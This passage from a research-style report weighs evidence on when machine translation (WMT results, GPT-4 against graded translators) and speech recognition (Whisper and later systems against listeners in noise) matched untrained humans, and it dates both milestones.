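English to German is also the only direction where a parity claim held up in a careful retest. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) re-examined three results from WMT's 2019 competition, all involving a system from Facebook. From English to German, translators preferred the human version 37% of the time and the machine's 35%, effectively a tie. From English to Russian, they clearly preferred the human version. From German to English, there were two human translations, and the machine tied with one and lost to the other. Only two translators judged the English-to-German tie, on about 300 sentences. Freitag and colleagues tested different systems a year later and found a clear human lead, so the tie may have been due to that year's human translation or to asking translators which version they preferred,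 which is a less demanding test.

### What this means for the lower bar

These criticisms were aimed at claims about professionals, and they do not all carry over to a comparison with an untrained bilingual.

The objection about context still applies almost entirely when machines are compared with amateurs. Somebody translating a letter for a parent knows whether it concerns an aunt or an uncle, and can choose the right pronouns without any training. A machine that gets them wrong is making a mistake an amateur would seldom make. However, the survey question is about what a well-funded laboratory could build within a year. The errors arose largely because the systems translated one sentence at a time, and in 2018 researchers were already working on systems that used the whole document. The errors are therefore weaker evidence against feasibility than against the systems of the day.

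The objection about source texts also applies under the lower standard, since people mostly need translations of text originally written in the other language. It weakens Microsoft's result but not the Czech one.

Rater skill matters less, because the milestone doesn't name a judge and allows for clumsy wording, which is much of what professional raters penalized in CUBBITT's Czech. The gaps that Freitag and colleagues measured also look smaller when the comparison is with an amateur translator. From Chinese to English, the best machine's extra 1.5 points per segment equal one additional major error in every three or four segments, and an untrained bilingual could plausibly make that many more errors than a professional. Skilled raters would still be useful in a test of the milestone, because a fluent mistranslation can mislead a reader whether a person or a machine produced it.

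Doubts about the quality of the human translations can even strengthen the case for the machines. Toral and colleagues found so many mistakes in part of Microsoft's human reference that they suspected it was the work of an inexperienced translator or badly corrected machine output. If they were right, the tie is weaker evidence about professionals and stronger evidence about the kind of person in the survey question. Professional translations also vary in quality. For their 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the Chinese articles from another vendor. It left out some of the meaning in 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 34 for Microsoft's system. Raters of whole articles found no significant difference in meaning between the two translations, though they strongly preferred the human English.

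Two of the studies come closer to a direct test. Google's 2016 comparison used people "fluent in both languages", without saying whether they had any training, and the machine fell just short of them in French and Spanish and further short in Chinese. Hassan and colleagues also reported that their system beat "crowd-sourced non-professional translations", which sounds like the survey's standard. By this they appear to mean WMT's own English text, which scored 62.1 in their test. But half of that text was the original English, so raters marked down genuine English sentences for failing to match a flawed Chinese translation. Hassan and colleagues also thought that many crowd translators had only a rudimentary grasp of one of their languages, so beating them doesn't show that the system matched someone fluent in both.

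The studies make it likely that by about 2018 the best systems came close to an untrained bilingual at translating news between English and a few well-resourced languages, apart from errors of context. They support little beyond that. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists three difficult languages for the milestone: Chinese, Czech and Arabic. The parity studies tested Chinese and Czech, always paired with English, but not Arabic. For Czech, they compared machines with people only on translation from English. Hassan and colleagues said their result might not hold for other languages or subjects, especially where training data is limited.

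There is even less evidence about other kinds of text. CUBBITT seemed to do best on business and politics and worst on entertainment and art, although 53 articles are too few to be sure. Less than 1% of its translated training data was news, and most of the rest was film subtitles, so such a system can evidently learn from one kind of text and translate another. But all of its back-translated text was news, which would have helped especially with news. *Performance of machine translators in translating French medical research abstracts to English*, a later comparison of ten abstracts, found that CUBBITT tended to score higher than the original English versions. Because those versions already existed, the French may itself have been a translation, which would have made the task easier, as in Microsoft's test.

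## When did machines translate as well as an untrained bilingual?

Machines most likely reached this milestone between 2023 and 2025. Nobody can date it exactly, because most tests compare machines with professional translators instead of untrained bilinguals. These tests are better evidence that machines had met the milestone than that they hadn't, since a machine that translates worse than a professional may still match an untrained bilingual.

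The most useful evidence comes from the yearly WMT competitions and from a study that compared GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, with translators at three skill levels.

### GPT-4 against junior, mid-level and senior translators

*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan et al., 2024) compared a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with junior, mid-level and senior translators from one company. A junior translator might be a graduate student of the language with a year or two in the industry. A mid-level translator might have three to five years' experience or be a native speaker of the target language. Senior translators had at least ten years' experience and an advanced certificate. None of the translators were allowed to use machine translation. The study also included Seamless, a conventional neural system from Meta.

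The test had eight parts of 200 sentences each. Six covered general text, in both directions between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. The other two covered technology and biomedicine, from Chinese into English. For each part, two experts marked errors without knowing who had produced which translation, and two more experts checked their work.

| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors |
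|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | 29.5 | 17.4 | 28.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Junior | 18.2 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Mid-level | 20.2 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| Senior | 12.0 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

These are error scores adjusted for length, so lower is better. Overall, GPT-4 did about as well as the mid-level translators and slightly worse than the juniors. GPT-4's score for major errors was twice the seniors', and Seamless's was more than four times GPT-4's.

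The results varied by language pair. Between Chinese and English, GPT-4 had a better accuracy score than the juniors (29.6 against 36.0, where lower is better), but the seniors did much better than both, at 12.4. Between Chinese and Hindi, where the company had no juniors, GPT-4 roughly matched the seniors on accuracy but scored worse on fluency. Between Russian and English, the juniors had the best total score and the seniors the worst, so either the company's grades are only a rough guide to quality or the study had too few translators to show the difference between grades.

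The breakdown by text type is less favourable to GPT-4 than the overall scores. On Chinese-to-English news, its accuracy and fluency scores add up to 33.6, against 23.6 for the juniors. The totals are 65.6 and 54.2 for technology, and 24.7 and 16.9 for biomedicine. GPT-4's totals are 20% to 50% higher, though Yan and colleagues call most of these gaps slight.

Whether GPT-4 met the milestone depends on how well an untrained bilingual would have translated the same sentences. Junior translators have studied the language and done paid work, so they should make fewer mistakes with names and technical terms. But a Chinese graduate student of English is still writing in a foreign language, while the survey's bilingual is comfortable in both. The child of immigrants might write more natural English than the junior but get more of the terminology wrong. I would guess that the two are close on everyday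 text and that the junior is better on technology, but the study can't confirm either.

GPT-4 and the human translators also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 was often too literal. It translated "the Safer Transport Command", the name of a police unit, into Chinese as a command centre for safer traffic. A person can look up such a name, but GPT-4 had no web access in this test. The human translators sometimes guessed at missing information. One took a sports fan's remark that a player called Daley was "entering his 2nd year" to mean that Daley was two years old. More context would probably have prevented that mistake, but a test on single sentences gives little context to either GPT-4 or human translators.

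### How a language model translates

A conventional translation system learns mostly from sentences paired with their translations. A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing in many languages, most of which doesn't include translations. Developers then train the model further on instructions and good responses to them, after which a user can ask for a translation in ordinary words. The model produces the translation one piece at a time, as earlier neural systems did, but each step also depends on the instruction. The instruction can specify formal German or Egyptian Arabic, or list terms the translation must use.

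A language model processes the instruction, the source and the translation so far as one sequence, and attention connects each new piece of the translation to all of it. The source can be a whole article. Microsoft's 2018 system wrote "his family" about the shooter Zhang Binbin because it processed one sentence at a time. A language model with the full article can use any earlier sentence that shows Zhang is a woman. Its training data also included long documents, in which names and pronouns usually stay consistent.

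Some language models can't reliably translate long texts. In the 2025 WMT competition, the organisers asked models to translate whole documents, and fell back on single paragraphs when a model failed or lost the paragraph breaks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, Anthropic's Claude 4 translated 68%, and a small Llama model from Meta translated 27% (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

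Developers can also improve a translation by using more computation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin et al., 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 competition in which a language model translated each passage and then repeatedly refined the result. Language models then compared the candidate translations in pairs, and the candidate with the most wins became the final translation. This is slow and expensive, but the survey's definition of feasible sets no limit on cost.

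### Machines against professionals at WMT

WMT's recent competitions cover more languages and kinds of text than the study of GPT-4. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings for 11 language pairs. The 2025 competition had human ratings for 16, and professional agencies supplied translations for 15 of them. The design avoids two weaknesses of the 2018 parity claim because every text originated in the source language and raters saw each passage in context. The texts included fiction, social media posts and speech transcripts as well as news. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in a passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

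| Result for the professional translation | 2024 (11 pairs) | 2025 (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in first place | 4 | 5 |
| Tied for first with at least one machine | 4 | 1 |
| Behind at least one machine | 3 | 9 |

These counts come from the ranking tables, which show the human translation in the top group in eight pairs in 2024, not the seven given in that year's summary. In 2025, professionals ranked first outright from English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese to Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat them in ten pairs, but the result for one of these, English to Maasai, means little because the human and machine translations both scored under 10.

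The 2024 results are already strong evidence that machines have met the survey's lower bar. Where the professionals alone ranked first, they led the best machine by 1.9 points in Spanish, 0.7 in Japanese and 0.1 in Russian, but by almost nine in Icelandic. An untrained bilingual would have to be very nearly as good as a translation agency to beat the best machines in the other ten pairs.

Results from earlier years suggest that the change came between the 2023 and 2024 competitions. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at the WMT tests in which experts mark and classify every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three tested in 2024. The languages changed from year to year, so the fairest comparison is English to German, the only pair tested in all three years. For that pair, the two human translations ranked first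 and third of 16 in 2022, the single human translation ranked first of 13 in 2023, and the two human translations ranked sixth and ninth of 19 in 2024. The 2024 differences were small, and WMT's own analysis put both human translations in a 13-way tie at the top.

The rating method can change which translation ranks first. From English to Spanish in 2024, raters who scored each passage from 0 to 100 put the human translation alone in first place. In the error-marking test for the same pair and year, Kim and colleagues found that it came eighth of 15. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which re-rated a sample of the 2024 translations, also found that different methods gave inconsistent rankings, though machines beat the human translation on accuracy. A one-point lead in any of these tables is therefore weak evidence about who translates better. The exact order matters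 less for the survey's question, since both methods put good machines close to professionals.

### What harder texts changed

By 2024 many machine translations were scoring close to 100, so the organisers made the 2025 test harder. They used a neural network to predict, from the source text alone, how badly machines would translate each document, and kept the most difficult news, speech and social media documents. The English news consisted only of opinion pieces, which tend to use more complex language than event reports. For the human ratings, they then chose the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

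Seven language pairs had scores on the same scale in both years.

| Language pair | Professional, 2024 | Best machine, 2024 | Professional, 2025 | Best machine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 89.4 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 92.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 93.1 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 91.8 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Russian | 89.2 | 89.1 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
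| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.7 | 93.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |

Difficult texts favoured human translators in Japanese and Icelandic. From Japanese to Chinese, which WMT scores on a different scale, a tie in 2024 became a clear human win. But in Chinese, Czech and Russian, the professionals' scores fell much further than the machines'. The size of each fall is uncertain because the raters, agencies and method of averaging all changed between the years. Part of the difference is also due to newer models.

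Some of the human translations may have been poor. In 2025 the organisers had two language models rate the professional translations, and the Russian one got the lowest average of the 13 they checked. In 2024 the Hindi translation finished behind six machines, and the organisers already knew it was below standard, although the agency insisted it was flawless. Kocmi and colleagues say that WMT's agencies don't revise their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a sworn translator would. Beating an agency's ordinary work is easier than beating the best human translators, but it should still be harder than meeting the survey's standard.

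Raters may also be biased towards machines. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers tend to favour literal machine translations over freer human ones. In the 2025 competition, paid crowd workers with a good record rated the Russian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Serbian translations. A researcher with translation experience re-rated 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the official raters had missed obvious errors, including words that don't exist. The researcher thought the official ratings might have undervalued the human translation, but still rated Gemini's clearly higher.

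### Czech, Chinese and Arabic

The evidence for machines is strongest in Chinese, one of the three difficult languages named in the survey question. From English to Chinese, GPT-4 did slightly better than the professionals in 2024, and ten systems scored higher than the human translation in 2025. The 2025 raters were 39 professional translators or linguists, but their scores for the same passages agreed only weakly. The result also depends on the source language, since the human translation from Japanese to Chinese was better in 2025.

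In Czech, the human translation tied with the best machines in 2024, when 20 people did the rating. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT both beat the human translation by a statistically significant margin, but one person did all the rating. That person's taste could account for a gap of two to four points, but it is much less likely to hide the fact that a machine translates worse than an amateur.

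Arabic is harder to judge because WMT tested Egyptian Arabic, a dialect that differs from the Modern Standard Arabic of most books and newspapers. The human translation came first in 2025 with 78.5, followed by GPT-4.1 with 77.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and nine of them scored below 4. A fluent Egyptian would rarely make that mistake. But the survey question was about "Arabic", and people who need a news article or official letter in Arabic usually want the standard language, which lost points in this test. According to three raters who agreed closely with one another, GPT-4.1 did nearly as well as a professional even in the dialect.

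Nearly all of these results are for translation out of English, and none of the 2024 or 2025 language pairs with human ratings had English as the target. That probably makes the tests harder for machines, because most language models were trained on far more English than any other language. The study by Yan and colleagues is the better source for translation into English, but it didn't include Czech or Arabic.

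### Fewer unaided translators in 2026

The 2026 competition is less useful for dating the milestone. WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, so their translations can't show how well a person translates alone. It also planned to have no human translation for many of the 23 language pairs.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an entry in the conference's contest for automatic scoring, gives partial evidence from a language model that scored the competing translations. Human translations made from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 over seven language pairs, in the middle of the field. Machine translations that people had corrected averaged 1.3 over six pairs, ahead of every system. By this model's scores, people could still improve on the machines' work, even where their own translations from scratch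 ranked lower.

The judge may simply prefer translations that stay close to the source, as corrected machine output does. The entry's developers leave that question to the human ratings. Automatic scores can also be badly wrong. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a case in which systems had to translate a film dialogue from English into Kazakh, and three widely used automatic measures all gave the best score to a fluent translation into Russian instead.

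### Which types of text?

The milestone covers "most types of text", and there is less evidence on this point. The table gives the highest score any translation, human or machine, received for each type of text in 2025.

| From English to | Fiction | News | Social media | Speech transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 83.7 |
| Czech | 96.1 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 88.4 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 80.8 |

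Fiction scored highest in all three languages, which is surprising because literature is reputed to be the hardest thing to translate. However, the fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Raters who look for errors can also give full marks to a translation that is correct but dull. The scores suggest that machines can convey a plot accurately, but they are little evidence of whether a reader would enjoy the result, and no evidence about poetry. The survey's untrained bilingual would probably also lose much of an author's style.

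Speech transcripts scored lowest on average. The systems received automatic transcripts with recognition errors, which could cause mistranslations. They could also use the original recordings, but many language models used only the text, while the raters judged the translations against the video. An amateur who watched the video would avoid many of those mistakes, but comparing the systems with that amateur would partly test listening.

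The 2024 Czech-to-Ukrainian test comes closest to the everyday letters and messages that the survey question brings to mind. Much of its material came from users of a free translation app, many of them Czechs and Ukrainians writing to each other. It included personal messages, official correspondence and dictated text, as well as news and school exercises. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.0 and the professional translation 92.7, a statistical tie. An untrained bilingual would have found it hard to match either score.

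Machine translation looks weakest on legal and technical writing. A test of 16 systems translating English to Hindi in the 2024 competition found that all of them struggled with legal and technical texts, as well as conversation and poetry. In announcing a contest on specialist terms, WMT (2025) described machine translation of general text as nearly human in quality for well-resourced languages, but said that translation of scientific, financial and legal texts was far from solved because they need the correct term every time.

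But that is the standard for a professional translator. Someone with no training will also struggle with a clause about joint and several liability, and may not know the legal term in either language. Showing that the milestone is unmet for contracts would require a test in which amateurs translate them better than machines do. An amateur might do better with an hour and a good dictionary, but the survey question doesn't specify whether the person may look things up.

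The evidence for medical text is slightly more direct. In 2023, GPT-4's error total on Chinese biomedical text was almost 50% higher than the junior translators'. But the sentences came from news sites, so they were probably easier than a discharge summary or a drug leaflet. A trained junior would presumably also handle medical terms better than an untrained bilingual.

Machine translation of informal and dialect writing remains uneven. Tests that accompanied the 2025 competition found that even the best systems had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Native speakers have little trouble with slang from their own community, so informal and dialect writing are among the few kinds of text where an amateur might still have had an advantage over the machines.

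### Dating the milestone

The earliest date the evidence can support is 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. The November version came close to trained junior translators between English and Chinese and between English and Russian, and did at least as well as mid-level translators between Chinese and Hindi. Conventional systems had done well only between languages with plenty of translated text, so this was the first good sign that one model could cover most popular languages. This date depends on untrained bilinguals being somewhat worse than junior translators, and the difference may be small for Chinese-to-English news. Stronger evidence would require a blind test comparing that version of GPT-4 with untrained bilinguals on the same whole documents, in Czech and Arabic as well as Chinese.

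An even earlier date, around 2018, would require counting news as "most types of text" and a few language pairs as "most popular languages".

The evidence from the summer of 2024 doesn't depend on guesses about juniors. The best machines tied with or beat professional agencies in seven of 11 language pairs and came within two points in three more, on fiction, social media and speech as well as news. Under the survey's definition of feasible, a result from mid-2024 suggests a somewhat earlier date, perhaps late 2023. Someone who thinks the 2024 texts were too easy, or who wants to see Arabic tested, would rely on the 2025 competition instead. There, machines did better than professionals on harder Chinese and Czech texts, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, nearly matched them in Egyptian Arabic.

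One could still argue that machines haven't met the milestone. One way would be to give each type of text equal weight, so that contracts, patents, medical records and poems count as much as news and email, and then show that untrained bilinguals do better on most types. Another would be to point to widely spoken languages that have had less testing, such as Bengali, Indonesian, Turkish and Vietnamese, for which the 2025 competition used only automatic scores. Either argument needs results from amateurs, and the failures would have to be ones that a well-funded lab could not fix within a year. The known weaknesses, such as wrong legal terms and the wrong form of Arabic, don't look that hard to fix. A developer can give a model a glossary, and GPT-4.1 could already write Egyptian Arabic when most systems could not.

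The evidence therefore supports a date between early 2023 and mid-2025, with 2024 as the best single estimate.

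## When did machines transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person?

Several research teams have tested ordinary listeners and machines on the same noisy recordings. These tests are closer to the survey's question than any of the translation tests. In English, the best systems matched listeners in 2022 or 2023, depending on the test. People may still do better in echoing rooms or when several people talk at once.

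Researchers had announced human parity in transcription as early as 2016, but only for telephone calls.

### Telephone calls in 2016 and 2017

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded calls. The set includes Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. A few months later, IBM researchers announced a more accurate system but said it had not reached human parity, because their transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers had (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*).

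| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| The best of the three, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The human error rates differ because the two companies tested people differently. Microsoft included the calls in a week's ordinary work for its transcription vendor, without mentioning the test. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. IBM's vendor knew about the experiment. It chose transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts, and had a senior colleague check their work. IBM then used the result of the transcriber who made the fewest errors.

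Extra care can't explain the whole gap on CallHome. Even IBM's least accurate transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers after checking. Context may explain more of it. Microsoft's transcribers got short segments from one side of a call, while IBM's could listen to the entire conversation, according to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). Hearing the whole conversation helps with family calls, where the speakers share knowledge that an outsider lacks. Microsoft's transcribers also left out many more short words. They missed "I" 73 times in the CallHome recordings, while IBM's best transcriber missed it 20 times.

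Neither company measured how well the survey's "typical human", a nonprofessional, transcribes speech. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on similar calls, in which quick transcripts differed from each other by 9.6% and very careful ones by 4.1% to 4.5%. An untrained person would probably do no better than the quick transcribers. If so, both systems beat such a person on Switchboard, but the result on CallHome is harder to guess.

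The machine's mistakes were also similar to people's. Stolcke and Droppo, who had worked on the Microsoft system, found that the speakers it transcribed least accurately tended to be hard for the human transcribers too. The main difference was that the system often wrote a hesitation such as "uh" as an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh". It did this 45 times in the CallHome recordings, compared with five times for the transcribers. At a conference in 2017, the researchers showed visitors a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, next to the correct text. Visitors identified the human one in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

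These results don't meet the milestone, because a phone call is much easier to transcribe than speech in a noisy place. The callers speak directly into a handset, and most of them are American. The Microsoft and IBM systems had also trained on about 2,000 hours of similar calls, and 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings. Saon and colleagues thought this overlap made the test too easy for machines. Stolcke and Droppo disagreed, because the other four speakers were about as much harder for the human transcribers as for the machines, but four speakers are too few to settle the question.

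Other kinds of speech remained difficult for several years. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) found that machines transcribed news programmes significantly less accurately than people did, and *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020) argued that machines were still far from transcribing spontaneous conversation reliably.

### Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, a month after AI Impacts finished collecting answers for its second survey. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Roughly two-thirds was English speech with English transcripts, and the rest was speech in other languages, with transcripts or English translations. The team tried to remove transcripts written by other speech recognition systems, since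 training on machine output can make a model worse. Signs of such a transcript included text entirely in capitals or without commas.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. Software first measures the sound energy in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second, which turns each segment into a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers. A transformer, the same type of network that recent translation systems use, then converts the grid into text, predicting each word from the audio and the words before it.

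The preceding words are especially useful in noise. If a crash of plates covers the end of "I'll have a glass of red wine", the decoder can give "wine" a high probability even if it is barely audible. People do much the same. For the same reason, the decoder can also produce likely words that nobody said.

Earlier systems could beat people on one set of recordings and do badly on others. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8% for people. By 2022 the best systems had cut the error rate to 1.4%. Yet Radford and colleagues found that on other recordings, systems trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. They point out that a machine usually trains on hundreds of hours of material like the test, while the person has had no practice.

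To make a fairer comparison, Whisper's developers tested it on collections of recordings they had not used to train it. The table compares a slightly improved version of Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier Meta system that does equally well on audiobooks.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 error rate | Whisper error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
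| Sentences read by volunteers (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Calls between friends and relatives (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |

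Whisper's 13.8% word error rate on Switchboard isn't comparable with the 5.8% that Microsoft reported in 2016, because Microsoft's system had trained on that kind of call and the two teams followed different scoring rules.

Radford and colleagues also sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five professional transcription services. The four services that used only people beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, beat Whisper by 1.15 points. Typical people are presumably less accurate than professionals, so by late 2022 Whisper was probably more accurate than a typical person on recordings like these. But the team chose the recordings to cover a range of conditions, not to test noise or accents in particular.

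In another test, the researchers mixed audiobook recordings with chatter from a pub. Many of the 14 other systems were more accurate than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all were less accurate when it was loud. This test didn't include human listeners.

### Listeners and machines in the same noise

Researchers describe the loudness of noise by comparing its power with that of the speech:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of speech / power of noise)

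At 10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 they are equal, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with native British listeners on sentences recorded with and without a cotton face mask. They added either pub noise or steady static with the same mix of frequencies as speech. Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI had released in November 2023, was significantly more accurate than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. The words in each sentence were hard to predict from one another, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, so Whisper could not have outperformed the listeners just by completing familiar phrases.

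Pub noise is the condition closest to the "noisy environment" in the survey question. A tie there is enough, because the machine only has to match a typical person. But every listener was a native British speaker, and the milestone requires a variety of accents.

*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, also from 2024, tests accents more directly. It compares human listeners with four recognition systems on English spoken by non-native speakers and mixed with static. Only Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, describes this result more cautiously, saying that Whisper matched the listeners only when the noise was fairly mild.

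One test shows how quickly machines improved. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings of about 11 seconds each. In the noisy recordings, the ratio of speech to noise ranged from 10 decibels down to −2.5, where the noise has nearly twice the power of the speech. Listeners could pause and replay the audio.

| Transcriber | Year of release | Error rate, clean | Error rate, noisy |
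|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| QuartzNet | 2019 | 5.4% | 41.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 2020 | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| Whisper Base, English | 2022 | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 2024 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 2025 | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The best system in 2020 made twice as many errors in noise as the listeners. Whisper Base matched the listeners in 2022, although it has about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest Whisper model. By 2025, Nvidia's Parakeet made about a third as many errors as the listeners.

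The test included only 60 human transcripts of noisy recordings. The listeners came from "diverse backgrounds", and some may not have been native English speakers. The researchers also capped the error rate for any one recording at 100%, which helps Whisper because its worst transcripts had error rates far above that. But the cap can't explain why Parakeet and the newer Whisper model did so much better than the listeners.

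Machines do less well on tests based on the methods of hearing clinics. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* summarises a study in which modern systems ranged from normal to mildly impaired compared with human listeners. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measured the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener or machine gets half the words right. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Yet they also estimated that it could beat people with normal hearing on American English without echo. Perhaps Whisper benefits more than people do from predictable sentences.

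Aldholmi's test in Arabic shows that the results depend on who the listeners are. Listeners and Whisper transcribed sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding a plane.

| Words correct at a signal-to-noise ratio of | 10 dB | 5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students with normal hearing | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 10 blind listeners | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
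| 10 listeners with hearing loss, without hearing aids | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% |

The difference between Whisper and the students was not statistically significant. The paper's separate figures for commands and questions don't agree with these averages, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but those figures don't show a clear lead for either side at the loudest noise level. The students could replay each sentence as often as they liked, which a person in a noisy room usually can't do. If Whisper roughly matches people even in Arabic, a language with much less training data than English, it is more likely to match them in English too.

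### Echoes, distance and overlapping voices

Most of these tests added noise to clean recordings. In a real room, the speaker may be several metres from the microphone, sound bounces off the walls, and people talk over one another. Whisper's error rate on the AMI meetings rose from 16.9% with headsets to 36.4% with a distant microphone recording the same meetings.

The CHiME challenges are competitions in recognizing speech in everyday noise, and CHiME-6 uses recordings of dinner parties in people's homes. Whisper got about a quarter of the words wrong on CHiME-6, even though Radford and colleagues tested it on recordings from microphones the guests wore instead of the distant ones.

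A typical guest at the party would almost certainly follow the conversation better than the machine did. Two ears help a person separate voices from different directions, and a guest can also see who is talking. Someone listening only to a recording from one distant microphone has neither advantage and might do no better than the machine. Radford and colleagues didn't test human listeners on these recordings, so the error rates alone don't show whether a person would do better with the same audio.

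Hoffner and colleagues provide the best evidence that people do better than machines in echoing rooms. In their German tests in such rooms, Whisper needed a signal-to-noise ratio at least 5.9 decibels higher than listeners did to get half the words right, which means about four times as much speech power relative to the noise. Much of that gap may be due to the language, since they also found that Whisper needed a ratio 4.9 decibels higher in German than in English. If the effects of language and echo simply add up, the gap in English could be as small as one decibel, but only a test in English could confirm that.

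Newer systems still make more errors when speech echoes or comes from a distance. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems on English recordings with simulated echo and distance. For read sentences, the average error rate rose from 4.1% to 9.5% with echo and 15.8% with distance. For conversation, it rose from 19.9% to 31.9% with echo and 26.0% with distance. The best systems probably did better than these averages.

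*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) uses real recordings instead of simulated rooms. They contain natural background noise, some distant speakers and occasional overlapping speech, but the benchmark excludes recordings that were largely unintelligible. On English, error rates ranged from 6% to 28% for Google's Chirp 3 and from 8% to 29% for Microsoft's Azure service, depending on the subject.

These figures show that transcription is still difficult, but they don't show that people do it better, because they include no scores for listeners. The most useful new test would compare listeners and machines on speech recorded in places that were actually noisy. *A Semi-spontaneous Dutch Speech Dataset for Speech Enhancement and Speech Recognition* (De Groot, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would be suitable, since it contains recordings of 80 people speaking in noisy public buildings.

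Echo is a stronger objection to counting the milestone as met than overlapping voices are. The survey question mentions accents and noise, and many noisy places are indoors, where speech can echo. The question doesn't ask the machine to transcribe several people speaking at once. The task is closer to transcribing one customer's order in a busy café than transcribing a dinner party where everybody is talking.

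### Accents and unequal error rates

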